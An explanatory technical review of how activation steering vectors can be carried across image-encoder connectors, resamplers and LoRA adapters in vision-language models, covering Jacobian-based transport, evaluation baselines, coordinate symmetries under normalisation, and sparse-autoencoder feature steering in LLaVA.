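# Carrying steering vectors across modality connectors and adapter modules

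## Steering vectors, connectors and adapters

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a neural network's internal state while it runs, to push its output towards a concept or behaviour. A vector for happiness makes a language model write more cheerfully, and one for "unknown" makes it decline more questions. The technique changes no weights and adds almost no computation, so researchers use it both to control models and to test what their internals encode. Most of this work has used single models that handle only text. Many current models also take in images or sound through an extra module, and developers often fine-tune a model further after its release. A vector found in one part of such a model, or before the fine-tuning, may not work elsewhere or afterwards, in which case someone has to convert it or make a new one.

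### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. Nearly all language models are transformers, which update these vectors layer by layer. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the picture of this process that most steering work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. After any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. At the end, the model compares the stream with one row of output weights per token in its vocabulary, and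 the resulting scores determine the next token.

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector inserted at layer 16 remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream's individual coordinates mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two separately trained models can therefore represent the same concept along directions whose coordinates look unrelated, so a vector may need a change of coordinates before it works somewhere new.

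### How to make a steering vector and apply it

The usual recipe is a subtraction. Collect N pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept of interest, record the activation at one layer for each input, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs per concept. Their text pairs were short sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and they took the activation at the last token. For images, they had an editing model make the same picture happier and sadder, and averaged the activations over all image positions. Subtracting one member's activations from the other's mostly cancels what the pair shares, such as the subject or the framing.

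*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants of this recipe. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Inference-Time Intervention shifts the outputs of chosen attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. A fourth method takes the first principal component of the differences instead of their mean. Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Any direction in the dictionary can serve as a steering vector.

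Another source of steering vectors is the linear probe, a classifier that detects a concept from the activation h. Its weights w form a readout direction, and the inner product of w and h gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. People often reuse w as a steering vector, but a direction can track a concept very well and still be a mediocre choice for changing the output. A good probe discounts directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, so w tilts away from the line that joins the two class averages. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous family of directions, running from such a covariance-adjusted probe to the plain mean difference, for both detection and steering in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations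 of layer, model and concept.

Applying the vector takes one line:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The experimenter also has to choose the layer or layers, the token positions, and the unit for α. Zeng and colleagues rescale v to length one and add it at a series of neighbouring layers, while Sadeghi and Becker make the push proportional to the length of the activation they add it to. If α is too large, the output becomes incoherent text or broken images, so every method works only within a limited range of α.

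### From image to answer

Most models that answer questions about images follow a common template, which Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, describe as an encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is usually a vision transformer. It divides the image into small square patches, perhaps 14 pixels on a side, and produces one feature vector per patch. The connector, also called a projector, turns those features into vectors of the width that the language model expects. These image tokens then take their places in the input sequence beside the word tokens, and the language model runs over the whole sequence. In the notation of Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, slightly simplified:

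answer = LM( [ C(E(image)) ; Emb(text) ] )

where E is the encoder, C the connector, Emb the lookup table for word vectors, and the semicolon joins two sequences end to end.

The most useful distinction between connectors is whether they reduce the number of positions. In *To Preserve or To Compress*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a connector feature-preserving if it outputs as many tokens as it receives patches, and feature-compressing if it outputs fewer.

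| Connector | What it computes | Example | Patches in, image tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear layer | x = Wf for each patch | LLaVA | unchanged |
| Two-layer MLP | x = W₂ φ(W₁f) for each patch | LLaVA-1.5 | 576 in, 576 out |
| Patch merger | joins 4 neighbouring patches, then a two-layer MLP | Qwen2.5-VL | 576 in, 144 out |
| Resampler with learned queries | weighted averages over all patches | Idefics2 | 576 in, 64 out |

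The simplest design is a single trainable matrix W, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced with the model LLaVA. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix in LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two linear layers and a nonlinear function φ between them. Both designs process each patch separately, so each patch becomes one image token, in the same order. The merger in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) concatenates the features of four adjacent patches before its MLP, so each image token represents a square of four patches.

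A resampler breaks the link between a token's position in the sequence and a place in the image. It has a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, and each query uses attention to gather a weighted mixture of features from the entire image. The Q-Former in *BLIP-2* (2023) is a small transformer of this kind that outputs 32 vectors whatever the image's resolution. A researcher who wants to steer only the left half of a picture can still find the matching image tokens after an MLP connector, but may not be able to after a resampler. Any of these connectors may also lose some visual detail.

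Two families of models depart from the template. *Flamingo* (2022) places new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of the language model, which let the text positions draw on the resampler's output. The image never enters the token sequence, so a vector meant for the image tokens in the language model has no tokens to act on. The second family keeps the image tokens but also adds visual features at several layers of the language model. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its encoder, passes each through its own merger, and adds the results to the activations of the first three language-model layers (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A vector added after the encoder's last block therefore reaches the language model only through the main merger, while the features added at those three layers remain unsteered. IBM's Granite models use a variant of this scheme,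 which *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares with Qwen's.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the standard way around it. *LoRA* (2021) freezes a weight matrix W₀ of size d × k and trains only a product of two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + BA, with B of size d × r, A of size r × k, and r much smaller than d and k

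For an input z, the layer now outputs W₀z + BAz. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter's output always lies in the span of B's r columns. At r = 1, BA is a single column b times a single row aᵀ, so the adapter adds the fixed direction b multiplied by the number aᵀz. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) notes that this amounts to a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

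### Three different moves

People speak loosely of "transferring" a steering vector, and the word covers three situations that need different evidence.

Sometimes a steering vector has to cross a module into another activation space. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, took directions for words from Llama-3.1-8B, which reads only text, and used them on Qwen3-VL-2B's image patches before the merger. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and those patches have 1,024 each, so the directions can't be added directly. Each needs a counterpart in the patch space, and computing it is transport in the strict sense. A vector that starts in the encoder's space can instead be added there, and the connector then carries it across.

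Other experiments keep the vector in one space but apply it to tokens of another modality. The dimensions match, so a vector made from sentences can be added unchanged to image tokens at the same layer, though it is less obvious whether this should work. Zeng and colleagues averaged the activations for happy images, sad images and happy sentences in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. The average for happy images was over ten times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images. Researchers call this separation between modalities the modality gap. Steering may still work despite the gap, because a steering vector is a difference between activations. If image activations were just text activations plus a constant offset, the offset would cancel in the subtraction and both modalities would yield the same vector.

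In the remaining case, the vector stays in place while the weights around it change. LoRA doesn't alter the model's dimensions, so an old vector still fits the fine-tuned model, and there is no error message if it has stopped working. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. They run the same images through a multimodal model before and after LoRA fine-tuning and average the change in activations for each concept.

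*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that BLIP-2 keeps its language model frozen, so a vector from the original text model is used in a model with the same weights. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the merger, then unfroze the entire model for roughly 2.1 trillion tokens of further pretraining. Adding a vector from the text-only Qwen3 to Qwen3-VL's image tokens therefore changes both the modality and the weights, and if the vector failed, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

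### What counts as success

The natural baseline for a carried vector is the native vector, which is extracted in the same space and modality where it is applied. Recovery is the carried vector's effect divided by the native vector's effect. To measure each effect, Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge whether steered outputs showed more of the intended concept, then summarised its verdicts over a range of steering strengths. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of it on text.

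Recovery is measured relative to the effect of the native vector, so a weak native vector can inflate it. Text vectors averaged recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20 on images in two other models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, probably more because the image vectors were weak than because transfer was excellent. The native score was about 0.44 in each, against 0.83 in UniAR. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) rightly calls the fresh vector a reference and not an upper bound. Using a different baseline can change the result even more. When Murphy and Brostow rotated word directions from language models into image classifiers, the result had 84% of the effect of the best linear map they could fit, but 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. Only the second figure is recovery in the sense used here.

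Controls have to rule out the possibility that any added vector would have had the same effect. A common control is a random vector of the same length, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses. A single random direction is a weak control, though, because random directions can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at high strengths. A sharper test for a fitted map is to fit the same kind of map on wrongly matched pairs. Murphy and Brostow did this when steering one half of a picture showing two dogs. Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half 92% of the time with the properly rotated vector, 100% with the native vector, and never with the shuffled map.

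Steering strength can distort a comparison as badly as a missing control. Murphy and Brostow compared a rotation with an unconstrained linear map, the ridge map, for carrying vectors into Qwen3-VL. At one shared strength, the ridge map scored 85% and the rotation 72%. When they tuned each map's strength separately, on pairs of classes that did not appear in the test, the rotation scored 87% and the ridge map 84%. In experiments that moved number representations between text and images, *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports a recovery of 0.53 for direct reuse, 0.72 after a rotation, and 0.91 after a single scale factor also corrected the length. A vector with the right direction but the wrong length can easily be mistaken for one that does not transfer. Sadeghi and Becker instead set each direction's strength so that all of them disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, though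 this does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task itself.

Many papers also report cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It predicts steering only loosely. Across concepts, layers and models, Zeng and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.38 between the cosine similarity of text and image vectors and how well they transferred. In Emu3.5, the cosines were near zero for every concept except colour, yet text vectors steered images well. Part of the reason is that some directions don't affect later layers, so two vectors that differ only along those directions have the same effect even if their cosine similarity is low.

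Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, take this argument furthest. For each of five traits, they made one vector from mean differences and one from principal components. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the differences in behaviour were small. The theoretical point is sound, but the experiment is weaker than it looks because it compares the two vectors only with each other, and two vectors that barely steer would also produce similar behaviour. Finding similar effects at a cosine as low as −0.54 raises that suspicion. Cosine similarity alone therefore cannot show whether a vector transfers. Testing that requires adding the carried vector and comparing the output with the native vector's.

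## Theory: what a module does to a direction

Most modules amplify some directions and shrink or delete others. A connector does this to any vector added in the encoder, and a LoRA adapter changes how a matrix does it. Ordinary calculus gives one rule for vectors added to an activation and another for vectors used to score one. The two kinds of vector look alike when written down, but using the wrong rule can rotate a steering vector by almost 90 degrees.

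### Forward and backward

Suppose a module turns an activation h of n numbers into an output y = F(h) of m numbers. Its Jacobian J is an m × n matrix of slopes. The entry in row i and column j tells how fast output i changes as input j changes. A small displacement δ at the input then produces

F(h + δ) − F(h) ≈ Jδ

This is the forward rule: a steering vector δ added before the module acts after it as Jδ.

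A readout direction u belongs to the output side, where it gives the score uᵀy. The displacement δ changes that score by

uᵀ(Jδ) = (Jᵀu)ᵀδ

Multiplying a readout direction u at the output by the transpose of the Jacobian J gives the corresponding readout direction at the input, Jᵀu. The dot product of Jᵀu with a change at the input equals the dot product of u with the change J produces at the output. Murphy and Brostow obtained their word directions this way, by multiplying a word's output weights by the transpose of an averaged Jacobian.

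Jᵀu generally differs from the displacement that J maps to u. For example, let the module be the matrix W = diag(2, 0.1), which doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second tenfold, and let u = (1, 1). The backward rule gives Wᵀu = (2, 0.1), which W maps to (4, 0.01), a vector almost entirely along the first coordinate. The displacement that W maps to u is (0.5, 10), and its cosine similarity with Wᵀu is 0.10.

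Per unit of length, the backward vector (2, 0.1) raises the score by 2.0, while (0.5, 10) raises it by only 0.2. The backward vector is the quickest way to raise the score because it lies mostly along the coordinate that W amplifies. Moving the output along u, rather than only raising its score on u, requires (0.5, 10).

### From a readout to a steering vector

When a matrix J has no inverse, the pseudoinverse J⁺ replaces it. J⁺ maps u to the shortest input displacement among those that J brings closest to u. Any matrix pairs perpendicular input directions with perpendicular output directions and scales each pair by a gain, called a singular value σ. When mapping u back to the input, the transpose multiplies each component of u by its σ, whereas the pseudoinverse divides by σ and drops the components where σ is zero. The two results point in the same direction only if the nonzero singular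 values for u's components are all equal, as they are for a rotation.

The weakness of the pseudoinverse is that dividing by small gains produces large steps. In the example, it takes a step of 10 in the second coordinate to move the output by 1, and in a nonlinear module a step that large may leave the region where J is a good approximation. A common compromise replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), which behaves like the pseudoinverse for large gains and like the transpose for small ones.

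Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Among all displacements that raise a concept's score by a fixed amount, they look for the one that least disturbs the model's predictions. If H measures how strongly each change in the final activation alters the probabilities of the next word, the disturbance is about ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ, and the best displacement points along

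G⁺Jᵀu

Both earlier answers are special cases. Setting G to the identity matrix penalizes all input steps of the same length equally and gives Jᵀu. Setting H to the identity penalizes all output changes of the same length equally and gives J⁺u.

The correction helps in practice, though by varying amounts. Wang and colleagues steered three text models towards verb inflections, such as "runs" instead of "run", and compared directions that changed the concept by the same amount. Adding Jᵀu directly disturbed unrelated predictions more than adding the corrected direction did, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. In about 30% of the Llama cases, however, the corrected direction disturbed them more. Verb inflections in text models are very different from objects in image tokens, so these results suggest a risk for image tokens but don't reliably estimate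 its size. The equation for the correction can also have no solution. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) solves a similar equation at the final layer and notes that when the model is nearly certain of the next word, H has low rank and the update is ill-defined. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small multiple of the identity to G.

### Through a connector

A single linear layer is the simplest case. If x = Wf + b, then adding δ to the patch feature f changes the image token by exactly Wδ, for every image and at every strength. The Jacobian is W, so anyone with the weights can compute the transported direction without running the model.

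The two-layer MLP of LLaVA-1.5 computes x = W₂φ(W₁f + b₁) + b₂, and its Jacobian is

J(f) = W₂ · diag(φ′(W₁f + b₁)) · W₁

The middle factor has one gate per hidden unit, and the patch determines how far each gate is open. If φ is the ReLU function, it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a hidden unit's input to φ is −1 for one patch and +1 for another, an edit that raises this input by 0.5 leaves the unit's output unchanged for the first patch and raises it by 0.5 for the second. An edit that raises the input by 3 takes it from −1 to 2 for the first patch, so the output rises by 2, although the Jacobian gives a change of zero. With a smooth φ the gates open gradually, but the direction of Jδ still varies from patch to patch. *Beyond Objective Expressivity* (2026) uses the same product of weights and gates for encoders with ReLU units, and measures the distortion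 by the Jacobian's condition number, which is the largest gain divided by the smallest and equals 20 for the matrix W above.

A patch merger takes in a 2×2 square of patches, so its Jacobian has four blocks, J = [J₁ J₂ J₃ J₄]. Adding δ to one patch changes the image token by J₁δ, and adding it to all four changes the token by (J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₄)δ. The first layer has separate weights for each corner of the square, so the four blocks can differ and their contributions can partly cancel. A vector that works on a whole picture may therefore have unexpected effects where the edge of a steered region cuts through a square. Murphy and Brostow's edits to half a picture avoided this problem because each half was 12 patch columns wide, so the boundary fell between squares.

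For a resampler, consider one attention step, in which query q produces the token x_q = Σₚ a_qp W_V f_p. Here W_V is a weight matrix and the attention weights a_qp add up to 1. Adding δ to the single patch p gives, to first order,

Δx_q ≈ a_qp [ W_V δ + (k_qᵀδ) W_V (f_p − f̄_q) ]

where k_q is the direction along which the query scores patches and f̄_q is the average patch under its current weights. The first term carries the content of δ. The second appears because δ also changes how much attention the patch attracts, and it can point somewhere quite unrelated to the concept.

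Adding δ to every patch is simpler. All the attention scores for a given query change by the same amount, so the attention weights stay the same and each token changes by exactly W_Vδ. One attention step therefore keeps a uniform edit uniform, but spreads a local edit across every query that attends to the edited patch. The exact result requires that the queries attend only to patches and that no normalisation comes first. It does not hold across a stack of layers like BLIP-2's Q-Former, because there are nonlinear steps between the attention steps.

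When an encoder connects to the language model by several routes, as in Qwen3-VL, the Jacobians of those routes add. Murphy and Brostow held the side-route features fixed when they differentiated back to the final vision block, which is exact for an edit at that block. An edit further upstream would reach the language model through both the merger and the side routes, so a Jacobian through the merger alone would miss part of its effect.

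### Directions that disappear

If Jδ = 0, the module deletes δ. Such directions make up the null space of J, and some always exist when the input is wider than the output. For example, a merger that takes in four patches of 1,024 numbers each and outputs 2,048 numbers deletes at least 2,048 of its 4,096 input dimensions.

The opposite limit applies to a connector that widens the representation. If a linear connector turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, all its image tokens lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. A vector from the language model usually has a component outside that subspace, which no edit in the encoder can reproduce. For a random direction, that component accounts for three quarters of the squared length. Text vectors may well have such a component, but native vectors from image tokens do not, at least immediately after the connector, because differences between image tokens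 stay inside the subspace.

Normalisation deletes a direction too. Most transformers rescale each activation to a fixed length before a layer reads it, and one common version, RMSNorm, computes √d·h/‖h‖ and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Leaving the gains aside, its Jacobian is

(√d/‖h‖)(I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²)

The bracket removes the part of δ that points along h, so lengthening an activation has no effect at that layer. The factor in front makes the effect of δ inversely proportional to the length of h. If image tokens have activations five times as long as word tokens, a text vector needs about five times the strength to rotate them by the same angle.

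*JLD* (2026) gives a measured example of how much of a change can be irrelevant to a module's output. The method backpropagates gradients from a vision encoder's output to its first block on 100 images and keeps the 64 directions that most influence the output. Among 153 distortions of an image with equal pixel error, the length of the change within those 64 directions predicted the ranking of the changes in the encoder's output far better than the length of the whole change did. The equivalent for steering would be to multiply both vectors by J before comparing them.

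### One image, many images and a real edit

The Jacobian of an MLP connector depends on the input, so it applies only to one patch of one image. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain that such a local Jacobian becomes exact as the edit shrinks to zero, and that its usable radius is smaller where the function curves more sharply. Researchers seldom consider that radius when they choose a steering strength, which has to be large enough to change an answer.

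Averaging J over many inputs gives one matrix for all of them. Murphy and Brostow prove that when the same small δ is added at every position, the averaged readout gives the correct mean change in the score, however much the individual Jacobians differ. But this mean can be zero even when the edit changes the score on every image, as happens if the slope is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest.

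An averaged Jacobian is also close to something more familiar. Yan and colleagues show that if h follows a normal distribution, then

average of J = Cov(F(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line fit from h to F(h). For normally distributed activations, averaging the module's derivatives therefore gives the same matrix as a linear regression of its outputs on its inputs. For other distributions the two matrices differ, and the regression also misses the curvature of F. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they were smaller for source layers closer to the output. Their formula for the total error adds the squares of the two, but the slope error should first be weighted by the covariance of h, so the trend across layers is more reliable than the total.

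There is also more than one way to take the average, so two average Jacobians for the same model can differ simply because they include different positions. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, start from a Jacobian for each pair of an encoder patch and a position in the language model. They add up the effects on all text positions, average over patches, and then average over images. They leave image positions out of the sum because the model produces no output there and because there are so many that they would dominate the sum.

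None of this is necessary for carrying a known vector forward through a connector. One can run the connector twice, once with the edit and once without, and subtract:

Δ = F(h + δ) − F(h)

This difference, Δ, is exact for that image at that strength. It equals δ multiplied by the average of J along the straight line from h to h + δ, so it accounts for every gate that opens along the way. Computing it takes a second pass through the connector, which adds very little compute because the connector is tiny compared with the language model. Averaging Δ over a few hundred images gives a single vector for the language model's side, and the spread around that average measures how much the single vector leaves out. If Δ points in a different direction for every image, no constant vector in the language model can replace the encoder edit. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) similarly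 splits the error of a shared steering signal into variation of the Jacobians between inputs and a remainder from curvature. Using more images helps to estimate the variation but does not reduce the remainder.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) provides a rare measurement of finite edits, though between two layers of a language model rather than across a connector. It records the displacement that each injected concept vector causes at a later layer, and fits a linear map plus a constant to 140 such pairs. On concepts outside the fit, the predicted displacement had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real one, compared with 0.44 for the original vector merely rescaled. Only the result for new concepts is informative, because a linear map can fit its training pairs perfectly when there are far fewer pairs than dimensions. It suggests that later layers change a vector's direction considerably, and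 do so in a fairly consistent way across vectors.

### After a LoRA adapter

An adapted matrix multiplies its input by W + (α/r)BA, where W is the frozen matrix and α/r is a constant that scales the adapter. (This α is a training setting and has nothing to do with the steering strength.) A displacement δ at the input now becomes

Wδ + (α/r)BAδ

The matrix's response to δ is unchanged exactly when BAδ = 0. If the columns of B are independent, this means δ is perpendicular to all r rows of A.

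With the same W = diag(2, 0.1), an adapter with r = 1, α/r = 1, B = (0, 1)ᵀ and A = (1, 0) adds the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate. The displacement (1, 0) maps to (2, 0) before fine-tuning and to (2, 1) afterwards, and these two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.89. The displacement (0, 1) maps to (0, 0.1) both times, because A maps it to zero.

For readouts, the backward rule now gives Wᵀu + (α/r)AᵀBᵀu, so the adapter doesn't change a readout's pullback when Bᵀu = 0. In the example, u = (1, 0) pulls back to (2, 0) before and after. But u = (0, 1) pulls back to (0, 0.1) before the adapter and to (1, 0.1) afterwards, a rotation of 84 degrees (cosine similarity 0.10), even though the adapter leaves the steering direction (0, 1) unchanged. So a probe that fails after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the corresponding steering vector has failed, or vice versa.

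With r = 16 and 4,096 input dimensions, a random δ has on average only 0.4% of its squared length in the directions that A responds to. A vector related to the fine-tuning task may have a larger share there, because training shapes A and B for that task. Anyone planning to reuse an old vector can compute the ratio of ‖(α/r)BAδ‖ to ‖Wδ‖ from the weights and the vector alone, for each adapted matrix that δ enters directly.

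A real model has many adapted matrices, and their position relative to the steered layer matters. Suppose an experimenter adds δ to the residual stream just before some layer.

Adapters upstream of that point never act on δ. They change the activation h to which it is added, so that all later Jacobians apply at a new starting point. If everything afterwards were linear, the effect of δ would stay exactly the same. Upstream adapters do change the native vector that a fresh extraction would find. For one adapted matrix that writes into the stream, and whose inputs z have stayed as they were, the new mean difference is

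v′ = v + (α/r)BA(z̄⁺ − z̄⁻)

where z̄⁺ and z̄⁻ are the average inputs with and without the concept. So the old vector can keep its old effect while the model has begun to represent the concept along a different direction.

Adapters in the steered layer act on δ immediately, through the query, key and value matrices or the first matrices of the MLP. The skip connection carries a second copy of δ past the layer unchanged, which limits how much of the total effect a single adapter can alter. If the experimenter adds δ to the output of an adapted matrix instead of its input, that adapter never acts on δ.

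Downstream, each adapter meets whatever the layers in between have made of δ. The condition has to hold for that transformed vector, at every adapted matrix in turn, and in a model with dozens of adapted layers it will almost never hold exactly. It doesn't guarantee an unchanged effect even then, because the layers are nonlinear. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, expand the MLP used in most current language models, which computes W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h), with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. Its response to δ is

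W_d[ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_g δ + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u δ ]

Even when an adapter on W_g satisfies BAδ = 0, it can have BAh ≠ 0. It then changes the gate terms φ(W_g h) and φ′(W_g h), so the module maps δ to a different output. An adapter on W_d also changes the final multiplication by W_d.

The mixed second derivative of a layer's activation, taken once in the adapter's scale s and once in the input x, summarises all these interactions. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive a steering vector from an adapter by scaling the adapter by a number s and differentiating the activation with respect to s. This first derivative depends on x. Its mean over a dataset is the best single vector in the least-squares sense, and they bound the error of using the mean by the size of the mixed derivative. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the mixed derivative also measures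 how the response to a change in x depends on the adapter's strength. An adapter that is hard to replace with a vector can therefore also change the effects of existing steering vectors. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the adapter amounts to adding a constant vector and doesn't change the effect of any other steering vector. For a single adapted matrix, the mixed derivative is BA.

### Changes of coordinates

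Rotating the residual stream, along with the weights that use it, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Without normalisation, the same holds for any invertible matrix M, if every activation h becomes Mh and M⁻¹ is built into the weights that read it. Murphy and Brostow work out that a steering vector δ then becomes Mδ and a readout v becomes M⁻ᵀv, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M, so only their product vᵀδ stays the same.

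Under the change of coordinates M = diag(10, 1), a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) and a readout (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product stays at 2, but their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.20. Whether the probe and the steering vector point the same way therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. So does the effect of adding a pulled-back readout Jᵀu as if it were a displacement. Carrying δ forward as Jδ gives equivalent answers in any coordinates, because J changes along with them.

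Normalisation removes most of this freedom. RMSNorm divides every activation by its own length. If M stretches some directions more than others, it changes this divisor by different factors for different activations, and no fixed matrix in the next layer can undo that. Murphy and Brostow prove that M can only be a rotation or reflection, up to an overall scale, provided that RMSNorm's gains have first been folded into the next layer's weights. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, allows one extra shift, but this doesn't affect the pulled-back readouts.

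Leaving the gains in place further restricts which rotations and reflections are allowed. For example, if two coordinates have gains 1 and 2, rotating the stream by 45 degrees would require the gain step to be the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), but RMSNorm applies only one gain per coordinate. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, John Sweeney proves that the only rotations and reflections that keep one gain per coordinate are signed permutations, which can reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The theorem assumes that no two coordinates share the same gains at every normalisation in the network, and Sweeney found no such pair in the five public models he checked.

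| What reads the stream | Changes of coordinates that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| Linear layers without normalisation | any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm, gains folded into the next weights | rotations and reflections |
| RMSNorm, gains kept separate | signed permutations |
| LayerNorm, gains kept separate | permutations, plus one sign flip of all coordinates together |

The middle rows describe the same networks. Someone who only wants to move a steering vector can fold the gains and work with rotations. Comparing individual coordinates, such as lists of the ten most active ones, requires each coordinate to keep its identity, which limits the allowed maps to signed permutations. If a random half of the signs are negative, applying the permutation without them gives a vector whose expected cosine similarity to the correct one is zero. The hidden units inside a two-layer MLP connector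 can also be permuted, but their signs are fixed, because functions like ReLU treat positive and negative inputs differently.

Cosine similarities within one normalised model therefore reflect how that model works, and the pattern of similarities among a hundred words in one model can be meaningfully compared with the pattern in another. Murphy and Brostow also give a comparison that no invertible M changes. It replaces the inner product of two readouts with vₛᵀΣvₜ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, and so measures how much the two scores rise and fall together on real text. The raw cosine similarity between vectors from two separately trained models is meaningless, even when the models have equal widths.

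Any method for finding the map between two such models needs matched data, such as activations for the same words, because symmetry does not determine the map. Sweeney shows that no rule based only on what the models compute can single out one correct map, since a relabelled copy of a model computes the same function but needs a different map. Normalisation constrains each model separately, so a rotation may still fit poorly if training arranged the concepts differently in the two models. An adapted model and its base, however, share a starting point. LoRA leaves the frozen weights in their original coordinates, so it is sensible to try the steering vector unchanged first.

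## Experiments that edit the encoder and let the connector carry the change

The simplest way to get a concept across a connector is to add it in the image encoder and run the connector and language model unchanged. The connector computes the new image tokens, so there is no need to fit a map or estimate a Jacobian. Researchers change the encoder's activations and check whether the model's answer changes.

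### One feature at a time in LLaVA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose encoder is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. A single unit in CLIP often responds to several unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch features that leave layer 22. The autoencoder has 64 features for each of the layer's 1,024 dimensions, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as pencils.

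To steer, they place the autoencoder between the encoder and the connector. It approximates each patch feature f by a constant b plus a weighted sum of dictionary directions dⱼ with weights aⱼ. They overwrite one weight, a_k, with a chosen value α on every patch, and pass the rebuilt feature to the connector:

f′ = b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + (α − a_k)d_k

On a patch without the concept, a_k is usually zero, so the edit adds αd_k, an ordinary steering vector. But the rebuilt feature also lacks whatever part of f the autoencoder can't express. The baseline should therefore be LLaVA with the autoencoder in place and no weight overwritten, since a comparison with the original LLaVA mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of this reconstruction error.

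When asked to write a short love poem about a blank white picture, LLaVA at first wrote about the colour white. As α increased for the pencil feature, the poem began to include attributes of pencils, and eventually it was only about pencils. Negative values of α had the opposite effect. For a photo of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, lowering the knife feature made LLaVA first describe the knives as wooden utensils and then stop mentioning them, while it still described the board and the strawberries.

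These examples are hand-picked. For a systematic test, Pach and colleagues set one feature at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what the image shows in exactly one word. They scored each answer by the similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between the word and the 16 images that most activate the feature.

| Input | Features tried | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
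| One white image | first 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 random ImageNet photos | first 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For scale, ImageNet pictures paired with their correct class names averaged 0.283, and random pairs averaged 0.185. The gain from steering is about half of that range, 48% for the white image and 53% for the photos. (The paper gives it as about 22% of the range, but 22% is the increase over the unsteered score of 0.212.)

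That is a large effect for a single feature, but CLIP supplies both the features and the score, so an independent measure would be more convincing. The first 1,000 features are also probably not typical of all 65,536. This type of autoencoder has to be able to reconstruct its input from the first group of features alone, which favours broad, common concepts in that group, so rarer features may steer less well.

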